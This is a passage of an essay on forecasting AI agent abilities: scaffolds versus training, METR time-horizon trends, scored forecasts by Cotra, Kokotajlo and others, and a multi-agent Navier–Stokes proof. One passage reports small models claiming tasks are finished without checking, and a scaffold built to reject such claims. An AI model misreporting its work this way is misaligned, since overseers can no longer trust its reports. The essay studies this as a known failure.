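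The frontier forecast still looks better in logits, with a miss of 0.45 compared with 1.04 for the plain scaffold. The plain-scaffold miss is also large in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected plain-scaffold agents to reach 90% in January 2028. A straight line in logits from 54% to 90% passes 76.8% in about January 2027, more than a year after Opus 4.5 came out.

Some of the 23 points may come from differences between the two simple scaffolds. The 50-message limit, for example, could have lowered the scores used for the forecast. But mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, so its higher score did not come from giving the model more tools.

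The more likely explanation is that training took over work that scaffolds used to do. Nearly all the models used for the forecasts were built before developers began training models to reason at length and act as agents. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this change could make both forecasts too low, and some of the team already thought they were, according to Apollo Research's summary of the work, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Only the forecast for the plain scaffold turned out to be too low.

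The two forecasts together implied that good scaffolding would add 33 points in January 2026, but it added only about 4. A forecaster could therefore get the total roughly right while badly misjudging how much of it would come from the model and how much from the scaffold. A safety evaluator who relied on the low-elicitation forecast would have expected too little from a model running in a simple program that anyone could write.

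### Two forecasts without a verdict

Pimpale and colleagues also made forecasts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches human experts, and they assumed a maximum of 1.67.

| Benchmark | Best score in the simple-scaffold data | Forecast for January 2026 | Expected date of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, simple scaffold | 20% | 55% | 90% in June 2027 |
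| Cybench, best public agent | – | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (95% interval: April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench, low elicitation | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.0 in December 2026 (95% interval: August 2025 to May 2033) |

Scoring these forecasts fairly would require results from January 2026 under the original conditions. Those conditions are especially hard to reproduce for RE-Bench, because Pimpale and colleagues took its scores from METR and did not know the details of the scaffold. Without such results, the method's record on agents is limited to SWE-bench Verified. The forecast interval for when agents reach expert level on RE-Bench is nearly eight years wide, so a date inside it would be weak evidence for the method.

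### Three forecasts that were too high

Other forecasters made the same mistake about the best score on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, predicted 85% for mid-2025. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey predicted 88% for the end of the year.

| Forecast of the best score | Date it was for | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
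| AI 2025 survey | End of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| High-elicitation curve | January 2026 | 87% | 81% |

AI 2027's forecast covered the shortest period and had the largest error, 10.5 points. The best score was 72% when the period began, so a forecast of no change would have missed by only 2.5 points. At the end of the year, the best score was still below the forecast 85%.

Impossible tasks in the benchmark may explain part of the shared error. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that agents can eventually solve every task, but 27 of the 500 tasks had not been solved by any agent in Bulut's data. If those tasks are impossible, the highest possible score is 94.6%, and scaling the 87% forecast to that maximum gives about 82%. This correction is rough because a curve fitted with the lower maximum would have a different slope, and some of the 27 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible.

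A benchmark near its ceiling is also a weaker measure of the pace of progress. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, estimated that progress across its quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The forecasters had been too optimistic about a test, but they underestimated revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, and the survey's respondents had underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

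### Twenty-four hours by the end of 2026

Time horizons avoid the ceiling, at least in principle, because testers can keep adding longer tasks. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $D$ days, the forecast for $t$ days from now is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D}.$$

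To use the formula, the forecaster has to decide which past years to use for $D$. The choice mattered in January 2026, when Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40.

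Two weeks after her forecast, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the doubling times using a larger set of tasks. The table applies the formula to each doubling time, starting from five hours on 14 January.

| Years used for the trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Forecast for end of 2026 | Doubling time, revised tasks | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 17 hours | 197 days | 17 hours |
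| Since 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours | 131 days | 32 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 47 hours | 89 days | 78 hours |

All six forecasts extrapolate an exponential trend in the same measure, and the highest is more than four times the lowest. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours covered the slower trends but neither of the two fastest.

In February, METR estimated that the newly released Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. That was half of Cotra's median forecast, but ten months of the year remained, and in early March she wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. She now guessed that agents' time horizons on similar software tasks would exceed 100 hours by December, if they could still be measured.

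Time horizons had already become difficult to measure. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at METR's latest estimate of the pace. Of the 19 software tasks that METR expected to take a human more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, so few remained that could distinguish it from a stronger model.

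By November METR was using new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as the long-run trend, and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours.

Compared with that figure, Cotra's January median of 24 hours looks good and her March guess of more than 100 hours looks too high, but the tasks had changed. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been about 70 hours by November. Starting from the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval gives about 30 hours. The 12-hour estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may be harder than old ones that take humans equally long. Cotra was right that her January forecast had underestimated the pace of progress, but we can't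 tell from the November figure how far off its predicted horizon was.

Forecasters have also overestimated time horizons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant eight-hour horizons by August. METR estimated a horizon of 2.3 hours for GPT-5, the leading model that month, or 3.6 hours on METR's revised tasks.

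The accuracy of AI 2027's time horizon forecast depends on which curve counts as the forecast. AI Futures Project found that the time horizon for 80% success had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

### The pace is firmer than the level

A time horizon depends on estimates of how long each task takes a human, and many of these are rough. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the time estimates as large as the usual difference between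 people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. A forecaster can therefore be more confident that the horizon will double twice in the next seven months than that it will reach 108 hours. The slope could still be biased if METR hired more skilled people for its harder tasks, because it would then have underestimated how long those tasks take an ordinary expert. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

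The slope also depends on which tasks are used. METR's revision shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly by lowering the estimates for versions of GPT-4 and raising those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

Doublings of a model's time horizon do not all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty for AI rises with human working time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this range between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of under 4 minutes in the revised estimates, and Claude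 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of an hour. A trend fitted to those years may partly reflect how little difficulty rises across this range.

### What a trend already contains

Neither leaderboard trends nor time-horizon trends hold the scaffold's contribution constant. On a leaderboard, each new record may combine a better model with a better scaffold. METR's testing software changes less, but when developers train a model to plan for itself, a gain that once came from scaffolds counts as model progress. In its original paper, METR attributes the growth in horizons to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability, but does not measure how much each contributed.

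METR has also changed its own scaffolds. When it moved to new testing software, its estimate for OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164. Most such differences could be due to chance, but GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old software, which METR considers reasonable evidence that they were sensitive to the scaffold. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the tool-calling scaffold, so METR kept their old estimates at the start of the trend.

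The research group Epoch AI found indirect evidence that training for agent work has changed the rate of progress. Progress sped up on three of its measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically. It did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this kind of test, although the group has little data from before the change.

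As a simplification, suppose that model, scaffold and token budget each multiply the horizon by some factor. On a logarithmic scale their contributions add:

$$\log_2 H(t) = M(t) + S(t) + B(t).$$

A doubling time of 3.6 months means that the horizon $H$ doubles 3.3 times a year. If all of this growth comes from models, the horizon will grow tenfold next year whether or not scaffolds improve. If scaffolds account for one of the 3.3 doublings and then stop improving, the horizon will grow only fivefold, and the doubling time will lengthen to 5.1 months. Past values of $H$ are the same in both cases, so a forecaster can't distinguish them by fitting a curve, and would need to test older models in new scaffolds or new models in old ones.

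A trend made up of many small improvements to prompts, tools and training will continue as long as developers keep making them at the same rate. If the mix of improvements stays the same, a forecaster doesn't need to separate their effects. Adding a bonus for next year's scaffolds would count their effect twice, because the trend already includes it. Extrapolation works best for familiar kinds of work, tested in a consistent way, over a period that is short compared with the data behind the trend.

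The low-elicitation forecast failed because a new kind of training changed the sources of progress. Holding the scaffold fixed had seemed to isolate the model's contribution, but the training raised that contribution faster than the earlier data suggested. A forecast can also be too high. If one new scaffold quadrupled every model's horizon, it would add two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the current rate. If growth then returned to its earlier rate, a trend line fitted through the jump would overestimate the following year's progress.

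### Past the end of the tasks

An accurate forecast of benchmark performance can still be wrong about the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons with the length of tasks that OpenAI and Google report AI completing inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons were estimates converted from a general capability index, which adds error, rather than direct measurements by METR. Some gap is expected, because METR's original paper found that agents do much worse on less structured tasks.

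Judging forecasts by how much AI speeds up research can give different results from other measures. In early 2026, AI Futures Project judged AI's effect on software research to be behind AI 2027's schedule. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of that schedule. This assessment relied on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

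The meaning of a time horizon becomes less clear as tasks get longer. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught". METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects of that length require collaboration. Different reasonable ways of choosing long tasks could also produce quite different trends.

Scaffolds could make the problem worse. Cotra points out that a one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to divide, but a month-long software project usually splits into parts that different people can build. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, a scaffold might assign such parts to many agents, keep records, and make progress on a project of almost any size. The horizon could then grow far faster than any past trend. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough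 might take two months, but she thinks it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. The trend up to 27 hours provides little evidence either way, since few tasks of that length need a team.

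## Can new kinds of ability be named in advance?

Forecasters can't extend a trend line for an ability that no system has shown, because there are no past scores. They first have to think of the ability. They have done this by listing what models lack, studying why agents fail, and working out how hard a task is in itself. Several of them published forecasts between 2021 and early 2026 that can now be checked.

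### What is the model missing?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularised the word *unhobbling* in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that simple obstacles kept models from using much of their raw ability. A forecaster applying this idea lists what a person doing the job has that the model lacks, then asks what could supply each item. Aschenbrenner's list included background knowledge of the workplace, time to think, and the use of a computer. He expected these additions to turn chatbots into something like remote workers by about 2027.

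Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to new software over several weeks. On the first day, the customer tells it never to change the billing database. By the second week, the scaffold has shortened the history several times and lost the instruction, and the agent changes the database.

A person would have remembered the instruction or written it down. The model could do the same with a longer input, a file of notes, a searchable archive, or further training on what has happened so far. The forecaster can therefore predict that agents with better memory will complete projects lasting several weeks. But the forecaster can't tell from this list which of the four will work, or whether an agent that remembered everything would finish the job.

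### Reading failed runs

Failed runs can help answer the second question. *Towards Tractable and High-Resolution Agent Capability Forecasting*, a research proposal with no results yet, suggests having people and language models read the records of many runs and label failures such as losing sight of the goal, misusing a tool, or mishandling contradictory information. Researchers would then track how often each failure occurs in successive models and extrapolate those rates. This could show, for example, whether agents are improving because they persist longer or because they invent fewer tool commands.

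To forecast a new ability from such labels, one has to estimate what would happen if a failure disappeared. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts at the records project succeed, and that in 50 of the 80 failures the first fatal mistake is forgetting something. It is tempting to conclude that perfect memory would raise the success rate to 70%. But some of those 50 attempts would have failed later for another reason. If forgetting and other fatal mistakes occur independently and in a constant ratio, a success rate of $P$ rises to

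$$P' = P^{\,1-q},$$

where $q$ is the share of failures that begin with forgetting. Here $q$ is 50/80, or 0.625, so perfect memory would raise the success rate from 20% to about 55%. On a harder project with a success rate of 1%, the same fix would raise it to about 18%, which many people would call a new ability.

Before building the memory, developers can check this estimate by putting the forgotten instruction back into the model's input by hand and rerunning the failed attempts. If only 10 of the 50 then succeed, perfect memory would raise the success rate to 30%. The other 40 may have failed because the model didn't follow the instruction even when it was in the input.

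People can also interpret the same failures differently. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the researchers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett discussed models that could recall obscure theorems but failed puzzles requiring very little deduction. Erdil saw evidence of a deep gap in models' ability to act as agents, while Barnett saw an engineering problem that large-scale reinforcement learning might solve within years. The records alone could not settle who was right, and no records exist for tasks nobody has asked an agent to try.

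### How hard is the task itself?

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works best for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it cannot do at all, he recommends starting from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He estimates that four things would be enough to match a person at any mental task:

- about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second while working
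- about 10²⁴ operations of training
- as much training data as a person encounters while learning
- a learning algorithm as good as the one evolution found, which must fit in under 100 megabytes and have taken far fewer than 10⁴⁵ operations to find

Erdil thinks that for most tasks, developers can already supply all of these except the algorithm. To estimate when they will find it, he assumes that the search will take between the total computation used so far, probably 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and 10⁴⁵ operations, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. If the total grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, which gives a 16% to 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil rounds this to 20% and halves it to allow for errors in the model. He considers the resulting 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 too low, because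 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, which he supports only by the lack of a better way to narrow the range.

The argument is more useful for predicting the order in which abilities will arrive. Erdil expects AI to reach human level first where it has plenty of data and where evolution has not given people especially efficient algorithms, so he expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than perception and movement. By contrast, an influential study by Eloundou and colleagues had treated a job's need for scientific skills as a reason to expect it to be less affected by language models. The mathematical results of 2026 support the order Erdil predicted.

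The method predicts that agents will eventually manage the records project, because people do. It also suggests that they will learn it later than short tasks, because an agent can make 720 one-hour attempts, each of which developers can grade, in the 30 days that a single month-long attempt takes. But the method cannot predict whether the solution will be a file of notes or a longer input. For a full forecast, one would need to use the list of missing parts to identify a remedy, use the failed runs to estimate its value, and make a further assumption about how quickly developers will build it.

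### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the future. In it, programs made of many calls to language models, which he called "bureaucracies", first appear in 2022, along with hopes for an assistant that could be told "Buy me a USB stick" and would search, compare prices and make the purchase. By 2024, models write notes to themselves but easily get distracted. In 2025, developers concentrate on running models for longer inside bureaucracies. For 2026, he wrote, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned."

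These are impressive forecasts of scaffolds and agents, but Kokotajlo was wrong about how developers would train them. He expected developers to combine language models with game-playing systems, starting with the negotiation game Diplomacy. He says in Collier's interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that they instead used purpose-built training tasks in mathematics, coding and web research. His story also had AI matching expert Diplomacy players in 2025, but a specialised system called Cicero did so in 2022. Kokotajlo says Cicero matched people only when they did not know they were playing against a machine.

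Other parts of the story failed more completely. It predicted that AI propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, that companies would train no substantially bigger models in 2024, and that the chip shortage would ease. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* nevertheless sums up the story with "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. Readers of a detailed story with many claims tend to remember the ones that came true.

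Forecasters can misremember their own predictions. In the interview, Kokotajlo recalls predicting that good agents with their own computers would appear in 2025. His original forecast puts working assistants in 2026, and its main milestone for 2025 is the game Diplomacy. The difference is small, but his recollection makes the forecast look more precise than it was.

### Mechanisms without abilities

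Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in a footnote to *Frontier AI Regulation* that models mostly used tools designed for people. They added that as models became more important economically, "companies may develop tools optimized for use by frontier AI models", which would speed up progress. Such tools now exist, including the programmatic tool calling that raised every model's score on *LOCA-bench*. But they named no ability or date, and because they wrote only that companies "may" develop such tools, they would not have been wrong if none had appeared.

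In a 2023 online discussion, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said he expected growing gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning, and its answers with tools. He gave a 50% chance that dividing work among model calls without access to one another's text would help about as much as written reasoning. He guessed that training models on whole tasks from start to finish would make at most a marginal difference to their performance.

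Reasoning and tools have become central to agents. Kim and colleagues' comparison of teams found mixed results for divided work. The guess about training was wrong for coding agents, which improved greatly once developers began training models for such work. One of Christiano's opponents came closer and predicted that a company like OpenAI would rely mainly on reinforcement learning, and that its scaffolds would become simpler and less important. Christiano correctly expected that models trained this way would still use tools made for people and break tasks into steps that people can follow.

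The table records what each forecast specified.

| Forecast | Mechanism | Ability | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Programs of many model calls, trained on games | Assistants that work and shop online | 2026 | Arrived roughly on time, with different training |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | A model inside a larger trained system | Expert Diplomacy | 2025 | Arrived in 2022, in a specialised system |
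| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Models trained to persuade and censor | Propaganda strong enough to divide the internet | 2024 to 2026 | Mostly did not happen |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Tools designed for models | None named | None | Tools arrived; gains vary |
| Christiano, 2023 | Written reasoning, tools and divided work | No new kind named | None | Partly right; underrated training |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Workplace knowledge, time to think, computer use | A remote worker | About 2027 | Not yet due |

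Kokotajlo's forecast of AI assistants is the only one here that named all three and was broadly right. The assistants extended what people already wanted from GPT-3, and he says in the interview that he was partly lucky with the exact years.

### Failures and safe bets

Earlier forecasters often assumed that future AI would be a better version of the AI they knew. Erdil cites Frey and Osborne, who argued in 2013 that computers would depend on programmers to write rules for every situation. Language models later learned many tasks without such rules. Between 2012 and 2019, when most successful systems classified or predicted things, economists began to describe AI as a "prediction machine". Erdil also reproduces AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do, which does not mention programming, mathematics or image generation.

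Company leaders have made the opposite mistake of predicting advances too early. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three of their forecasts for 2025. Elon Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman expected fully autonomous AIs to join the workforce, and Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of all software code. In the Centre's view, none of this had happened by mid-January 2026. All three had detailed knowledge of unreleased systems, so inside information evidently does not guarantee an accurate forecast of timing.

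Other forecasts are hard to prove wrong. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn't Make Sense Anymore*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says that scaffolding could probably already get existing models to produce a thought-provoking novel. He names no scaffold or deadline, and readers could disagree about whether a novel is thought-provoking. Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) argues that AI will probably keep gaining new skills because it has gained so many since 2021. This is a sensible correction to the forecasts Erdil criticises, but almost any new skill would confirm it. The essay also says that the order in which skills will arrive is hard to predict.

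### Cotra's ten forecasts

Cotra made ten forecasts that are much easier to score. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each harder one. In August, she scored all ten with help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
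|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at Slay the Spire 2 as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a fairly coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
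| Game design | Make a passable two-hour visual novel from one paragraph | Probably done | Make a much longer or better game, comparable to named favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

With more than four months left, AI had managed two of the easier tasks, probably a third, and arguably one of the harder ones. Cotra concluded that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten forecasts are too few to test her probabilities closely. Even if 80% was the right probability for each of the five easier tasks, and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 26% chance that AI managed three or fewer of them by December.

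Cotra required a generic scaffold for both games, to measure how well the model learns by itself. Claude Opus 4.7 completed Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, the newer Claude Fable completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. In Slay the Spire 2, even with a scaffold built specially for the game, AI won only 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. Cotra also changed this forecast slightly, from comparing AI with a top player in January to comparing it with a player who had 50 hours of practice in August. AI still did not meet this easier standard.

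The children's party example shows why naming an ability isn't enough to forecast that it will appear. AI appeared to have every skill the job needed, but Cotra found no documented case of an agent doing it from start to finish. She suggests that an agent might manage it if someone put more work into the scaffold and spent more money on computation than a party is worth. Forecasting that an ability will appear therefore involves predicting that someone will want it enough to build the scaffold.

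The forecast about a mathematics paper is ambiguous because finding a proof and explaining it are different skills. By August, agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and Cotra felt they had met the forecast in spirit. Others doubted that agents could write the papers. In September, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released AI-assisted work on the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes him calling the first AI-written proof "the most horrendous I have ever read".

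AI progressed much faster in mathematics than Cotra forecast, and roughly as fast as she forecast in logistics and video. Erdil's method would suggest this order, because a proof is easier to check than the arrangements for a wedding. Cotra also says she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

### What arrived, and what the scaffold added

In 2021, Kokotajlo partly foresaw coding agents that work through a command line. His story includes a "web dev" skill that would use a professor's files to build a personal website. He imagined it as one part of a large bureaucracy, but a small scaffold turned out to be enough once developers had trained models for the work. With Opus 4.5, the minimal mini-SWE-agent came within about 4 points of Anthropic's private scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic has not disclosed how its scaffold produced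 the extra points, or how much the model had gained from training inside similar scaffolds.

Research agents were also a natural extension of existing work, since WebGPT was searching the web in 2021. The annual State of AI Report made a more daring forecast, that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper generated by an AI scientist. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* counts it as correct because a workshop accepted a paper by the system AI Scientist-v2. The same list predicted a hit video game built around generative AI, which did not appear. In Starace's experiment on general research questions, changing the scaffold and its tools raised Opus 4.7's score by 14 to 28 points. For commercial research agents, the public cannot separate such gains from the effect of training on web research.

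Predicting computer use took less foresight than it may seem. Anderljung and colleagues reported in 2023 that developers were already training models to use a mouse and keyboard, a year before Aschenbrenner put computer use on his list. Scaffolds made a large difference at first. On WebArena, GPT-4o scored nearly three times as high in its best scaffold as in its worst, but the later Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched GPT-4o's best score even in its own worst scaffold. This suggests that training now provides much of what better scaffolds used to add, though developers have not disclosed how much of the training involved using computers.

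Forecasters also named large teams of agents in advance. Kokotajlo's bureaucracies could contain many models. In January 2026, Cotra described teams of thousands of agents running experiments as part of nearly full automation of AI research, which she gave a 10% chance of happening by the end of the year. A team of this size appeared in mathematics that September.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

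The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, set in 2000, asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a team of agents proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI began work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Its agents ran on an unreleased model and worked in groups. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and exchange messages within their group. OpenAI told some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours.

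OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. It encouraged groups to try different approaches, used Codex to collect their most useful ideas, and put those ideas into new prompts. It also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in the formal language Lean and check it.

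Besides supplying extra copies of the model, the scaffold gave the agents tools, passed messages, and combined ideas from different groups. People chose the problems and decided where to send more agents. The agents also built on a strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine, the pair had already shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force they needed was not smooth. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster's unpublished work, though it cannot rule out that anonymised data from his use of its products helped improve its models.

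Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gives most of the credit to the model. In a Chinese report of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, 许's *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, he says using many agents contributed at most 10%. He does not explain how to measure such a share. In the interview itself, *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he says there is not yet very good science on multi-agent systems of this size. OpenAI has published no result for a single agent with the same model and number of tokens, or for a team without shared messages.

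How much the team of agents contributed also depends on whether the question is what AI can do or when it can do it. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages, or roughly 13 million tokens and 270 messages per agent. One agent at the same average speed would take about 100 years to write that many tokens. It might have needed far fewer, because it would not have repeated other agents' work. Still, Brown explains that the main reason to use many agents is to avoid such waits, even though they use computation less efficiently than one agent with all the information.

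Brown had expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2028. He based this on the difficulty of the mathematics that models could do, which had been growing about tenfold a year, measured by how long it takes people. He predicted the right kind of ability, but it arrived more than a year early. If he is right that the model contributed at least 90% of the result, most of his error came from underestimating the model, but if a single agent would have needed decades, the scaffold accounts for much more of the error.

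## Why is the next scaffold hard to foresee, and does searching for it help?

Forecasters can predict the right ability but the wrong scaffold, as Kokotajlo did with his bureaucracies of models. There are four arguments that scaffold designs are hard to foresee: there are too many possible designs, nobody can fully describe an invention before making it, almost anyone can build a scaffold, and models and scaffolds change together. None of these arguments is decisive. If the second is right, one way round the problem is to make the inventions now, by having a program search for better scaffolds.

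### A million designs from twenty parts

A scaffold with $n$ optional parts has $2^n$ possible designs. With five parts, Liu had 32 agents to test, but twenty parts would give 1,048,576. Running each once on SWE-bench Verified, at $350 to $500 a run, would cost $370 million to $520 million.

Running each design once would not be enough to find the best one. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it takes about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 percentage points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Real designs also vary in more than their choice of parts, since programmers can write each part differently and connect the parts in any order. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes the space of designs as "often very large or even unbounded".

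However, a forecaster only needs to find a good design, not the best one. If 1% of designs are good enough, 300 random tries have a 95% chance of including at least one, whether there are a million designs or a trillion.

Some evidence suggests that many designs perform alike. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, had a language model design many agents and found that the agents tended to get the same questions right. Their measure makes any two successful agents look similar, but a second measure showed the same trends. In Liu's experiment, too, the score depended mostly on whether an agent had tools.

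This reply works for ordinary gains but not for a rare design that is far better than the rest. If one design in a million is that good, 300 tries would almost certainly not find one. Finding none in 300 tries shows only that such designs probably make up less than 1% of the total. Even that estimate assumes the designs are picked at random, but people and language models mostly try designs that resemble ones they know.

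### Describing an invention before it exists

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by scientific methods. Anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already know its content, so it would no longer be a future discovery.

The argument fits scaffolds unusually well because a complete description of a scaffold is a program that anyone can run, whereas even a fully described bridge still has to be built. Someone who wrote in 2019 that a model should set out its reasoning before answering would have invented chain of thought rather than predicted it.

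But a forecaster can predict what an invention will do, such as give agents lasting memory, without knowing how it will work. Such a forecast is less informative because the memory's cost and reliability depend on the design.

Popper's argument also applies only to knowledge that nobody has yet. Many new scaffolds combine known techniques, so the missing knowledge is how well the combination works. A forecaster can find that out by building the scaffold.

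### Two people and 12,000 lines of code

A forecaster cannot follow everyone who might invent the next scaffold, because two people can write one, whereas training a leading model takes a large company. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for small models that run on a personal computer, with a core of about 12,000 lines of Python. In Wang and Huang's tests, a Gemma 4 model with about 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other open scaffolds.

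Much of that gap exists because the other scaffolds don't suit the model. Their developers designed them for large cloud models, and 31 of the 54 attempts using those scaffolds with this small model scored zero. Wang and Huang also chose the tasks and the scoring themselves.

But inventors tend to work on the same known failures. Small models often stop before making the required files, repeat one action until the budget runs out, or report success without checking. Wang and Huang list eighteen mechanisms, several borrowed from existing systems, and the failures each one addresses. One group checks the agent's files and rejects a claim that the job is finished if the checks fail. Switching off five of the six interventions in this group lowered the score by 0.152 on eighteen tasks not used in the design.

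Anyone who had read enough failed runs could have predicted that somebody would build such a check. Having many inventors may even make progress easier to predict, because one of them will soon fix a common failure if the fix is simple.

Predicting which fixes will work is harder. When Wang and Huang tested individual mechanisms in conditions meant to trigger them, two changed the agent's behaviour without a detectable change in score. Another removed the information it was supposed to protect, and three never activated.

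### When neither half stays fixed

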